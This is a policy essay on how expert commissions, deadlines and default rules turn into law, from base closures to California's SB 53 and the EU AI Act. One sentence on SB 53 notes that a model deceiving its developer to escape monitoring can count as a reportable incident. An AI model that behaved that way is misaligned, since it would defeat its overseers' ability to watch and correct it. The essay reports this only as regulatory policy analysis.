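In August 2010 the SEC adopted a rule without a long study of this kind. It would have required companies to include, on the ballots they send out for board elections, candidates nominated by shareholders who had owned at least 3% of the voting power for three years. Dodd-Frank had confirmed that the SEC could write the rule but had not required it to. Two business groups, the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce, sued.

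On 22 July 2011 a federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down. Existing law required the SEC to consider how its rules would affect efficiency, competition and the raising of capital. The judges held that the SEC had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits of the rule". It had not estimated what companies would spend to oppose shareholders' candidates. It had relied on studies that the court found unpersuasive, while discounting evidence that contested board elections could harm companies. It also had not properly considered whether unions and public pension funds might use the threat of a nomination to win concessions that other shareholders would not want.

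Critics of the decision argued that the SEC had weighed the conflicting research and that judges should not replace the agency's judgment with their own. Nobody could know how often shareholders would use a right they had never had, so demanding precise estimates favours the existing rules. The court's supporters could answer that the SEC had failed to make estimates that were possible, such as the cost of a contested election based on past ones. The SEC did not appeal. In 2012 it told its staff to involve economists from the start of each rulemaking, which makes a rule easier to defend but adds work before it can take effect.

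After the decision stopped the rule, New York City's pension funds and other large investors pressed companies one at a time to accept shareholder nominations. By the end of the decade most S&P 500 companies had done so, usually with the rule's 3% and three-year thresholds. Smaller companies, which attracted less pressure, mostly did not.

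## Deadlines, default rules and fast-track votes

Dodd-Frank gave regulators a deadline for the Volcker rule, but they finished more than two years late and faced no consequences. Legislators have tried stronger measures. An action-forcing clause requires an official or legislature to answer a recommendation by a set date. A fast-track procedure gives lawmakers a prompt vote on a proposal, and in some versions the proposal takes effect unless they reject it. A default rule, written into the statute, takes effect automatically if the responsible agency misses its deadline. Panels can also use their political standing to make a report hard to ignore.

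### A duty to respond

In 1972 Americans learned that the Public Health Service had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis for decades to study the disease. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act (*Public Law 93-348*), which created an 11-member commission to propose protections for people who take part in research. The secretary of health had 60 days to publish each recommendation and invite comments, then 180 days to decide whether to accept it. The secretary had to publish reasons for any refusal and act on accepted recommendations "as expeditiously as is feasible".

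The commission's main advice on research ethics committees, which Americans call institutional review boards, appeared in the Federal Register on 30 November 1978. A decision was therefore due by late May 1979. The department proposed rules that August, about 11 weeks late, and issued the final version on 26 January 1981. The rules required a board to approve most department-funded research on people, and listed what researchers had to tell their subjects.

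The department rejected part of the advice. The commission wanted the boards to review all research on people at their institutions, whoever paid for it. The department first proposed a version of this, then limited the rules to research it funded. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Final Regulations Amending Basic HHS Policy for the Protection of Human Research* (1981) explains that most people who commented on the point objected, and that the department's lawyers found no clear mandate for the wider rule in the 1974 Act. The Food and Drug Administration adopted nearly identical rules for the research it regulated, which included drug companies' own trials.

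The duty produced an answer and a public explanation, but Congress set no penalty for failing to finish a rule. In *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed protections for people in mental institutions, but no secretary ever adopted them. According to *History of Regulatory Efforts in the United States* (1998), the secretary blamed "a lack of consensus" and thought the general rules were sufficient. Robert Levine, a research ethicist, blamed the department for departing from the commission's advice. The department had suggested that independent monitors might have to check consent in all research on people in mental institutions, while the commission had wanted to require them only in some riskier studies. Many researchers objected to the stricter version. The department did adopt rules on research with children in 1983.

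In 1978 Congress extended the same 60-day and 180-day limits to every federal agency that received advice from a successor commission (U.S. Code, *Duties of Commission*). These deadlines for replying did little to speed up the work that followed. In December 1981 the new commission recommended that all agencies adopt the health department's rules as a common core, but the government did not publish its response until June 1986. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991), all the agencies had agreed on a text by March 1985, yet they issued the common rule only in June 1991.

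### Base closures: a list that takes effect unless Congress rejects it

Members of Congress often agree that the military has too many bases, but few will vote to close one in their own district. A 1977 law made large closures so slow and so easy to challenge in court that they practically stopped. In 1988 Congress gave the choice to a temporary commission. It used the same approach, with changes, in four later rounds, which the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* describes:

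1. The Secretary of Defense sends the commission a list of bases to close or reorganise.
2. The commission holds hearings, visits bases, and can add or remove items.
3. The President accepts the whole list or sends it back. If he never submits a list to Congress, the round ends.
4. Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list by law. Otherwise the Pentagon must start the closures within two years and finish within six.

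Members introduced ten resolutions to reject the lists, and one in each round came to a vote.

| Round | Vote to reject the list (for–against) | Major bases closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | House, 43–381 | 16 |
| 1991 | House, 60–364 | 26 |
| 1993 | Senate, 12–83 | 28 |
| 1995 | House, 75–343 | 27 |
| 2005 | House, 85–324 | 24 |

The procedure made base closures harder to block than an ordinary bill. Usually 41 senators can stop a contested bill, but blocking the closure list required a resolution that had to pass both chambers and would probably face a veto from the President who had just approved the list. With his support, 34 senators would have been enough to save it. Because Congress could not amend the list, members could not trade votes to rescue each other's bases. Members could also vote against the list to please voters at home, knowing that the closures would go ahead.

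The fast-track rules helped the list's opponents, since the list needed no vote. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures* (2015) explains that a committee lost control of a resolution to reject the list if it had not acted within 20 days, and that floor debate could last only two hours. These rules made it hard for leaders to avoid a vote. But each chamber can change its own procedures without a new law. In 2005 the House allowed only its majority leader, or someone he chose, to call up the resolution.

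According to *Military Base Closures* (2005), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, the Pentagon estimated that the first four rounds cut its domestic infrastructure by about 20%, and net savings had reached about $29 billion by 2005. The Pentagon used the fifth round to reorganise its forces as well as to save money, and the cost rose from $21 billion to about $35 billion. GAO's *Military Bases* (2013) found that the Pentagon had bundled several closures into single recommendations without giving the cost of each. Some recommendations also depended on events that came after Congress's chance to reject them had passed. Because the vote was all-or-nothing, members could not remove a bad recommendation even if they noticed it.

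The base-closure authority expired in April 2006, and Congress has not renewed it, although the Pentagon estimated in 2017 that 19% of its infrastructure was surplus. *Base Instincts* (2025), a report by Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against wasteful spending, attributes this largely to cost overruns in the 2005 round and members' fears for their local economies. The procedure overcame local opposition only when Congress had first agreed to use it.

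### The Medicare board that never met

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a permanent body with a similar power, the Independent Payment Advisory Board. The President would nominate its 15 members and the Senate would confirm them. The board was meant to slow the growth of spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Each year an official actuary would compare the projected growth in spending per patient with a target. If the projection exceeded the target, the board had to propose savings, and the health secretary had to carry them out unless Congress passed a substitute that saved as much. The law barred the board from rationing care, raising premiums or cutting benefits, so its cuts would have fallen mainly on payments to health care providers and insurers.

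The Independent Payment Advisory Board's duties never began because spending grew more slowly than the target. No president nominated any members. In 2015 and 2016 official forecasts put the first trigger in 2017, but the 2017 calculation moved it to 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017). The House voted in 2013, 2015 and 2017 to set aside the law's fast-track rules for its own proceedings. Nearly all the main medical groups opposed the board, according to AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018), and the American Medical Association's *Independent Payment Advisory Board* lists its repeal among the association's successes. In November 2017 the House voted 307 to 111 to abolish the board, and Congress did so in a budget law the next February.

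The board's automatic implementation procedure was never used, so the board's failure does not prove that such a procedure can't control health spending. But the board was politically much weaker than the base closure process. A closure list hurts a few dozen communities, so members from the many unaffected districts can safely let it pass, but every district has doctors and hospitals that Medicare pays. Congress also granted the base closure power for a limited time, whereas the board's power would have returned every time spending exceeded the target. The Congressional Budget Office expected the board to save only $15.5 billion from 2015 to 2019, about 0.4% of projected Medicare spending, which gave few politicians a reason to defend it.

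### Default rules in the 1984 hazardous waste law

In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write its main rules on hazardous waste. The agency issued most of them in May 1980, about two years late, and its detailed standards for landfills in July 1982. In 1983 several of its leaders left amid accusations that they had favoured polluters. Congress no longer trusted the agency to meet deadlines, so in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of November 1984 it specified what would happen if the agency missed them.

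The law set five dates for restricting the land disposal of untreated waste. The first, in November 1986, covered solvents and dioxins. The second, in July 1987, covered a group that included liquids with high levels of cyanide or toxic metals. The EPA had to deal with the other wastes on its lists in three batches, in August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990. It could set a treatment standard for each waste, and waste that met the standard could still go to a landfill. If it set none, a ban would take effect under clauses that people in the field called "hammers".

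The first two batches had a milder default. Until May 1990, a company could still send a waste that had no standard to a landfill, if the landfill met the newest design requirements and the company certified that no practical treatment existed. After that date the ban was complete.

The EPA issued its rules on or within days of all five dates. It did not finish the rules for every waste in the first two batches, so the milder default applied to the rest until it completed them in 1990. It had earlier missed a plain deadline under the same programme by two years. New leaders and pressure from Congress probably account for part of the improvement, but the hammer provisions also changed what companies wanted. Under the 1976 law, a company that disliked regulation gained from delay. After 1984, a company that relied on landfills needed the EPA to set a standard in time, or it would have nowhere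 to send its waste.

The drawback was that the EPA had to regulate hundreds of wastes in a hurry. It based most standards on what the best available treatment could achieve. This was faster than calculating the risk from each waste, but critics thought it sometimes required more treatment than safety justified. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that parts of the 1990 rule were too lenient under the statute, including its provisions for some wastes that companies had diluted. The agency then had a duty to regulate diluted wastewater that it considered low-risk, and Congress had to pass another law in 1996 to remove that duty.

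Congress had included some protection against mistakes. The EPA could postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked treatment capacity, and give individual companies further extensions. A landfill operator could also keep accepting a waste if it showed that the waste would not escape from the site while still hazardous.

### Unanimity, a drafted bill and continued lobbying

The 9/11 Commission had no legal power to make Congress respond. Its report appeared on 22 July 2004, and President Bush signed the law that created a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism centre on 17 December, less than five months later.

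The commission's design made agreement easier. Andy Wright and his colleagues at Just Security note that its ten seats were split evenly between the parties and that serving officials, including members of Congress, could not join. Slade Gorton, a Republican member, recalled that he and others chose not to write minority opinions that would weaken the report. According to Tama, the members had grown close over 18 months of work. When Bush's attorney general publicly blamed a Democratic member for earlier failures, the commission's Republican members defended her.

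Senators introduced bills based on the report in September, so Congress could start from legislative text rather than a list of ideas. In November two Republican committee chairmen in the House held up the final bill. The commission's leaders and victims' relatives campaigned publicly for it, and in December it passed the House by 336 to 75 and the Senate by 89 to 2. The commission had legally ended in August, but its members had raised private money to continue as a lobbying group. In December 2005 they graded the government's progress, giving it five Fs and 12 Ds. Congress passed a second law based on the recommendations in 2007.

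The fiscal commission of 2010 had a weaker guarantee of a vote. Some senators wanted to create it by statute and require Congress to vote on its proposals. In January 2010 that plan won 53 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, and several senators who had sponsored it voted against it. President Obama then created the commission by executive order, which could not bind Congress. The Democratic leaders promised a vote if 14 of the 18 members agreed, but only 11 did.

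Charles Blahous, who had directed an earlier presidential commission, thought that even 11 votes for such a bold package exceeded all reasonable expectations. The votes support Tama's view that sitting lawmakers make agreement harder. Five of the six members from outside Congress voted for the plan, but only six of the 12 lawmakers did. In March 2011, 64 senators signed a letter urging Obama to back similar measures. A year later, the House rejected a budget modelled on the plan by 382 votes to 38.

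Unanimity explains only part of the contrast. The 9/11 Commission reported three months before a presidential election, on an attack that had killed nearly 3,000 people, and it mainly proposed reorganising agencies. The fiscal commission wanted to raise taxes and trim Social Security at a time when nothing forced Congress to act. In August 2011 Congress tried to create that pressure itself. It gave a committee of 12 lawmakers until November to agree on savings, guaranteed their plan a fast vote, and provided for automatic spending cuts if they failed. The committee reached no agreement, and the cuts began in March 2013. They were meant to be intolerable to both parties, but enough members preferred them to a compromise on taxes and benefits.

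### Unelected power and early mistakes

Critics say legislators abdicate their responsibility when they set up commissions. As the Congressional Research Service summarises the charge, members take credit for dealing with a controversy and blame the panel if the result is unpopular. Tama replies that party loyalty and local interests often block measures that most voters support, so an unelected panel can make government more responsive. His argument is strongest for panels like the 9/11 Commission, whose proposals elected members still had to pass.

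A duty to respond transfers no power, since the official can always reject the recommendation. The base-closure process did give appointees a real decision, but Congress authorised each round in advance, the President could stop it, and opponents could get a vote. The objection to giving appointees power was strongest against the Medicare board, whose proposals could have taken effect year after year without a vote in their favour. KFF's *FAQs* explains that if the board had no members or missed its deadline, the health secretary would have drafted the cuts alone. Leaving the seats empty would therefore have given more power to a single appointee.

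Default rules do better on this test because elected legislators write the fallback themselves. But legislators must choose it years before it applies, when they know less than the agency will. Base closures carry a greater risk of permanent error because the government rarely rebuilds a base after selling the land. The useful checks on closures are therefore hearings and audits of the Pentagon's figures before the decision.

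Political pressure can also lock in mistakes. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, argued in 2004 that the 9/11 Commission's insistence on unanimity had denied decision makers a full range of alternatives. When a bill passes within five months of a report, legislators have little time to look for those alternatives themselves.

A sunset clause ends a law or body on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The U.S. Federal Advisory Committee Act applies one to advisory panels, which generally lapse after two years. Sunsets suit panels and temporary powers, but they are riskier for protective rules because opponents only need to block renewal. A review date, like the one in Japan's 2012 law on its nuclear regulator, instead requires officials to reconsider a rule while it stays in force. Legislators can add a duty to respond, which requires the agency to publish its reasons for keeping or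 changing the rule.

### Rules that need frequent revision

Fast-track votes are poorly suited to technical standards that change every year or two. The 2005 base closure round took about ten years from its authorisation to the last closure, and members of Congress could not amend individual items. Campaigns by former commissioners depend on public attention, which few technical amendments attract.

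Default rules work better if the fallback is simple and the agency can replace it without a new law. The 1984 ban was simple, but the agency could only partly replace it without a new law, as the wastewater dispute showed. A legislature could require companies to follow the best published standard until the regulator writes its own, and let the regulator change the requirement as the evidence changes.

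For later revisions, a standing regulator that must answer expert advice is usually the better choice. It can act quickly, as the American nuclear regulator did with its orders after Fukushima, and it can reject bad advice if it gives reasons. Experience with the research ethics rules suggests that the regulator should have a deadline for the final rule as well as for its reply.

A legislature can go further and give expert advice legal force while leaving an official in control of it. Under the 2010 health care law, American insurers must cover preventive treatments that a standing panel of doctors and scientists rates highly, and they get at least a year's notice of each new requirement. The panel can change its ratings without waiting for Congress. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because the health secretary can dismiss the panel's members and block their recommendations.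 That control makes an elected government answerable for the result, but it also lets a secretary who dislikes the advice stop it.

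## What expert reports on AI have led to so far

Governments have appointed many panels on AI since 2018, but none of the main ones came with a default rule or a legal duty on officials to respond. California offers the clearest test of what such a panel can achieve. Its governor vetoed a frontier AI bill and announced a group of experts on the same day, then signed a different bill a year later. Both bills and the experts' report are public, so anyone can compare them provision by provision.

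### The veto and the working group

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It mainly covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm.

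Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He wrote that any California rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

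The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom announced the expert group the day he vetoed the bill. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of large companies, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and expected work on new standards to follow in 2025.

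Three people led the group: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court; and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and issued its final report on 17 June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, set out eight principles:

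- Rules should be targeted, and should balance AI's benefits against its material risks.
- Evidence includes modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical cases as well as harm that has already happened.
- Early choices about technology and policy matter because they are hard to reverse.
- Policy can protect consumers while using the industry's expertise and rewarding good safety practice.
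- Companies should disclose more.
- Whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and public information all increase transparency.
- Governments need a system for reporting harm after a model's release.
- The threshold that decides who must comply should match the rule's purpose and be easy to change.

The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their own models, so the state should draw on their knowledge, but outsiders should be able to check it. An index of 14 major developers supported the case for disclosure. The developers' average transparency score was 31% for how they reduced risks and 15% for their models' effects after release.

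Bommasani and colleagues did not endorse or oppose any bill. In the final version of their report, they added evidence that had emerged since the veto, some of it since the March draft. For example, an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. They also paid more attention to models that companies use internally before release, a subject that later appeared in the law.

### From the report to SB 53

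Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, before the group had published anything. The version the Senate passed 37 to 0 on 28 May kept two parts of SB 1047, the protection for whistleblowers and the plan for a public computing cluster. Wiener added the main duties on companies on 8 July, three weeks after the final report, when he amended the bill to require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

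The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto and 104 days after the report. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) credits the report as a basis for the law and includes a statement of support from the three leaders.

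The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) repeat several of the eight principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues listed "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key ways to increase transparency. The findings list whistleblower protections and information sharing but leave out third-party evaluations.

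| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group's report | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish a redacted safety plan; send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance each year | Disclose training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects afterwards | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model; nothing on training data or later effects |
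| Incident reporting | Developers report within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; the public may also report |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Consider protecting people who report risks that break no law, and consider covering contractors | Protects reports of catastrophic danger even if no law is broken, but only from employees who work on safety risks |
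| Outside assessment | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Essential; also legal protection for independent researchers | Companies describe how they use outside assessors; no required audit and no protection for researchers |
| Thresholds | 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million; a state agency updates the calculation figure by regulation | Do not rely on computing power alone; make the measure easy to replace | 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue; a state department recommends updates |

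The law follows the report most closely on incident reporting. Lawmakers also came close to following it on outside assessment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) shows that in July the committee proposed annual independent audits starting in 2030, late enough for an auditing industry to develop, but the final law does not require audits.

The power to update the thresholds also became weaker. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise the threshold by regulation every year, and the original figure would have stayed in force if the agency missed its first deadline. The July version of SB 53 would have given a similar power to the attorney general. The final law replaced this rulemaking power with an annual study of the definitions by the Department of Technology, which sends recommendations to the legislature.

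SB 53 also fails to meet Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it would exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model with less computing power. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and applies most of its duties only to companies with high revenue. Bommasani and colleagues had also warned against relying on company size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. The legislature conceded in the statute that it might need another law to cover smaller developers.

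### What SB 53 left out

The largest difference between the two bills is that SB 1047 would have let the state stop a dangerous release. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they manage risk and to follow their own plans, but it doesn't say how much risk is too much. It leaves out four other requirements of SB 1047:

- Developers had to be able to shut down a model's training and every copy under their control.
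- Developers had a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm.
- Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.
- A new Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations that updated the bill's scope.

SB 53 also sets lower penalties than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that meant up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, less than many frontier developers earn in a day, but does not require proof of harm.

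The definition of an incident became much narrower between July and September. The July version required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Under the final law, a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, or meets another part of the definition. A foreign government could therefore steal a company's most dangerous model without the company having to tell the state until somebody was hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft increased the risk of critical harm.

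SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 in some ways. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must also publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a model. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count as an incident. *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, notes that deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

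### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. California's Office of Emergency Services has opened an online portal where companies and the public can report incidents and developers file their internal-use summaries, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office and the attorney general must publish anonymised summaries of them from 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the thresholds are due by the same date. Until then, the public has no official figures on how many incidents companies have reported.

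In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Such a lapse can now lead to a fine, where previously it would just have been a broken promise. But only the attorney general can sue, so the group could not take OpenAI to court itself. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's justice department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to do its work under the bill, and could not absorb the cost.

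### A delay, a weaker law, or the only law available

The case for delay is strong in one respect, because SB 1047 had already passed both chambers, and few of the bills in earlier sections got that far. Its main duties would have begun in January 2025, a year before those of SB 53. But the veto caused the delay, and Newsom could have vetoed the bill without appointing anyone. The working group may have made the veto easier to defend, since it let him reject the bill without rejecting regulation. That fits the survey finding that presidents lose little approval by handing a problem to a commission, but there is no direct evidence that he would have signed the bill without the group.

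SB 53 is also plainly weaker than SB 1047, though the experts are only partly responsible. They took no position on a shutdown requirement or a ban on dangerous releases, which made it easier for lawmakers to leave both out. But they asked for more outside assessment than the law requires, and lawmakers narrowed the incident definition and dropped the audits in the last two months, long after the group had finished. Newsom accepted SB 53 even though it shared SB 1047's narrow scope, which suggests that he mainly wanted lighter duties, despite what his veto message said about smaller models.

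The best evidence that the group enabled a law is how SB 53 changed after the final report. Before the report, the bill was about whistleblowers and public computing. Three weeks afterwards, it had disclosure and incident-reporting duties, partly in the report's own words. California's legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years, so in practice any law needed Newsom's signature, and it was hard for him to reject a bill based on advice he had requested. Wiener might have added similar provisions anyway, since they came from his earlier bill, but he would have had less reason to expect Newsom to sign it.

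New York enacted a law of this kind without its own commission. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. By then New York had California's text to copy, and Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

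The veto delayed California's law by a year and left the state with a less strict one. After the veto, the working group probably made the 2025 law broader than it would have been without the group.

### The European Union's expert group and the AI Act

The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and campaign groups. In April 2019 the group published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements, including human oversight, technical safety and transparency. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the result "ethics washing". He had helped draft a list of uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and complained that industry's representatives had got the group to soften these "red lines" into "critical concerns".

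His complaint described the guidelines fairly, but they did not take the place of a law, since no EU bill on AI was pending in 2018. In June 2019 the group recommended that governments ban the mass scoring of individuals, and the next month Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised legislation. The group finished its work in July 2020 with a checklist for companies. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it derived the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The guidelines played roughly the same role for the AI Act as Britain's voluntary licensing body did for the law on embryo research.

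The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, more than five years after the expert group published its ethics guidelines. The Act's bans, including one on social scoring, applied from February 2025. Its requirements for high-risk AI were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and national governments both backed those dates in 2026. On that timetable, the high-risk requirements, which draw more on the guidelines than any other part of the Act, will start to apply almost nine years after the guidelines were published.

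The rules for frontier AI took effect sooner, although the expert group had not asked for them. The 2021 proposal did not cover general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. A company that refuses to sign it must find another way to meet the duties.

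### The US commission, the Senate forums and the House task force

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018. Its 15 members, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, sent Congress recommendations in stages and published their final report in March 2021. The timing let them use the annual defence bill, as the Cyberspace Solarium Commission did.

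The defence law of January 2021 made the Pentagon's AI centre report directly to the department's second-in-command and set up a task force to plan shared computing power for researchers. The commission had sought both changes. In 2022 Congress approved more than $50 billion for the American chip industry. The commission had urged such spending, but so had many others, and members worried about China and supply shortages also supported the bill.

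None of these measures required an AI company to test a model or disclose a risk. The commission had mainly asked for spending, staff and reorganisation, so it would be unfair to blame it for the lack of rules it did not propose. Its record fits Tama's observation that commissions find it easier to change government than to impose costs on others.

The next two efforts came after ChatGPT's release, when regulation was being debated. From September to December 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed forums with more than 150 executives, researchers and campaigners. Their "roadmap" of May 2024 asked Senate committees to write bills and called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence federal spending on AI, a figure taken from the 2021 commission. In the House, the leaders of both parties appointed a task force of 24 members in February 2024. It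 published 89 recommendations that December, less than three weeks before the Congress ended.

Lawmakers ran both congressional groups, so neither was strictly an expert commission. The people who wrote the reports could also introduce bills and vote for them, which should have made it easier to turn the reports into legislation. Congress still passed no general AI law, though in 2025 it passed a narrow one against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, but the Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

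The forums may have postponed legislation, because they gave committees a reason to wait while public interest in ChatGPT was highest. There is little evidence that they replaced a law. Days before the first forum, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licences for developers of advanced AI, but only in outline, and no committee had approved such a bill. At least one later bill echoes the task force's work. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), drafted for the task force's Republican co-chairman, Jay Obernolte, defines a serious incident much as SB 53 does. It would override state law in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

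### The international panels

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit that Britain held in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The first involved 96 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. It does not recommend policies, and no government or regulator has to respond to it.

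Their work has still reached a statute indirectly. The California group based its account of AI's risks on the 2025 edition. It listed large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control as risks for which the evidence was unclear but growing. The findings in SB 53 name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, in the same order, but leave out jobs. The Assembly committee also quoted the international report's warning that both acting early and waiting for proof carry risks. An expert summary can therefore influence a law even when lawmakers have no duty to respond to it, but only if lawmakers somewhere already want to use it.

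The United Nations took longer to reach a similar arrangement. In October 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed an advisory body of 39 people. Its final report in September 2024 recommended, among other things, an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but not an international AI agency. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the dialogue and the panel, which was the advisory body's main achievement. It appointed the panel's 40 members the following February.

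The resolution requires the new panel to produce a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel presents it to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments discuss the subject but cannot adopt binding rules. Neither the dialogue nor any member state has to respond to the panel's findings, whereas Congress placed a duty to respond on the American health secretary in 1974.

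Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Governments are not obliged to meet his deadline. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to decide whether to press them.

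## Whether lawmakers should wait for more evidence on AI

California's working group and the international panels gathered evidence on AI but did not settle how much evidence a government needs before it imposes duties on companies. Some researchers want governments to hold off on strong measures until the evidence improves. Others reply that the evidence will not improve much until governments require companies to produce it.

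### The argument for waiting

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford computer scientist who later helped write the California report, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* with 16 other researchers. They argued that far-reaching measures need strong evidence, but they did not ask governments to do nothing.

The argument starts from the claim that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there is no past data to check the estimate against. Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17, and Sayash Kapoor, both Princeton computer scientists, make this claim in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down because many houses have burned. AI has never caused the kind of catastrophe people worry about, so any forecast, whether 1% or 50%, rests on judgment.

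Rules written with little evidence may aim at the wrong thing and then be hard to remove. Newsom made a version of this argument when he objected to SB 1047's focus on the largest models, though his veto message did not argue for waiting in general. Recombinant DNA, an older technology, is a better example of the danger. A strict, permanent statute passed in 1977 would have kept in place restrictions based on fears that most biologists gave up within a few years.

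The 17 researchers therefore wanted "highly committal policy" to meet a "high evidentiary standard". A ban on releasing a model would presumably count as highly committal, while a duty to report accidents would not. They were especially interested in marginal risk, the danger an AI model adds beyond what people can already do without it. For example, a model that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if the recipe is already easy to find in libraries.

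Uncertainty does not by itself favour waiting. Suppose a rule would cost companies $1 billion a year and prevent an accident that would cost $40 billion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the accident is above 2.5% a year. If nobody can tell whether the chance is 1% or 5%, the calculation supports neither adopting the rule nor rejecting it. Waiting makes sense if better evidence is likely to arrive soon and a mistaken rule would do more lasting harm than an accident. A decision not to regulate can also be hard to reverse, as the CFTC found when Congress removed its power over most derivatives for ten years.

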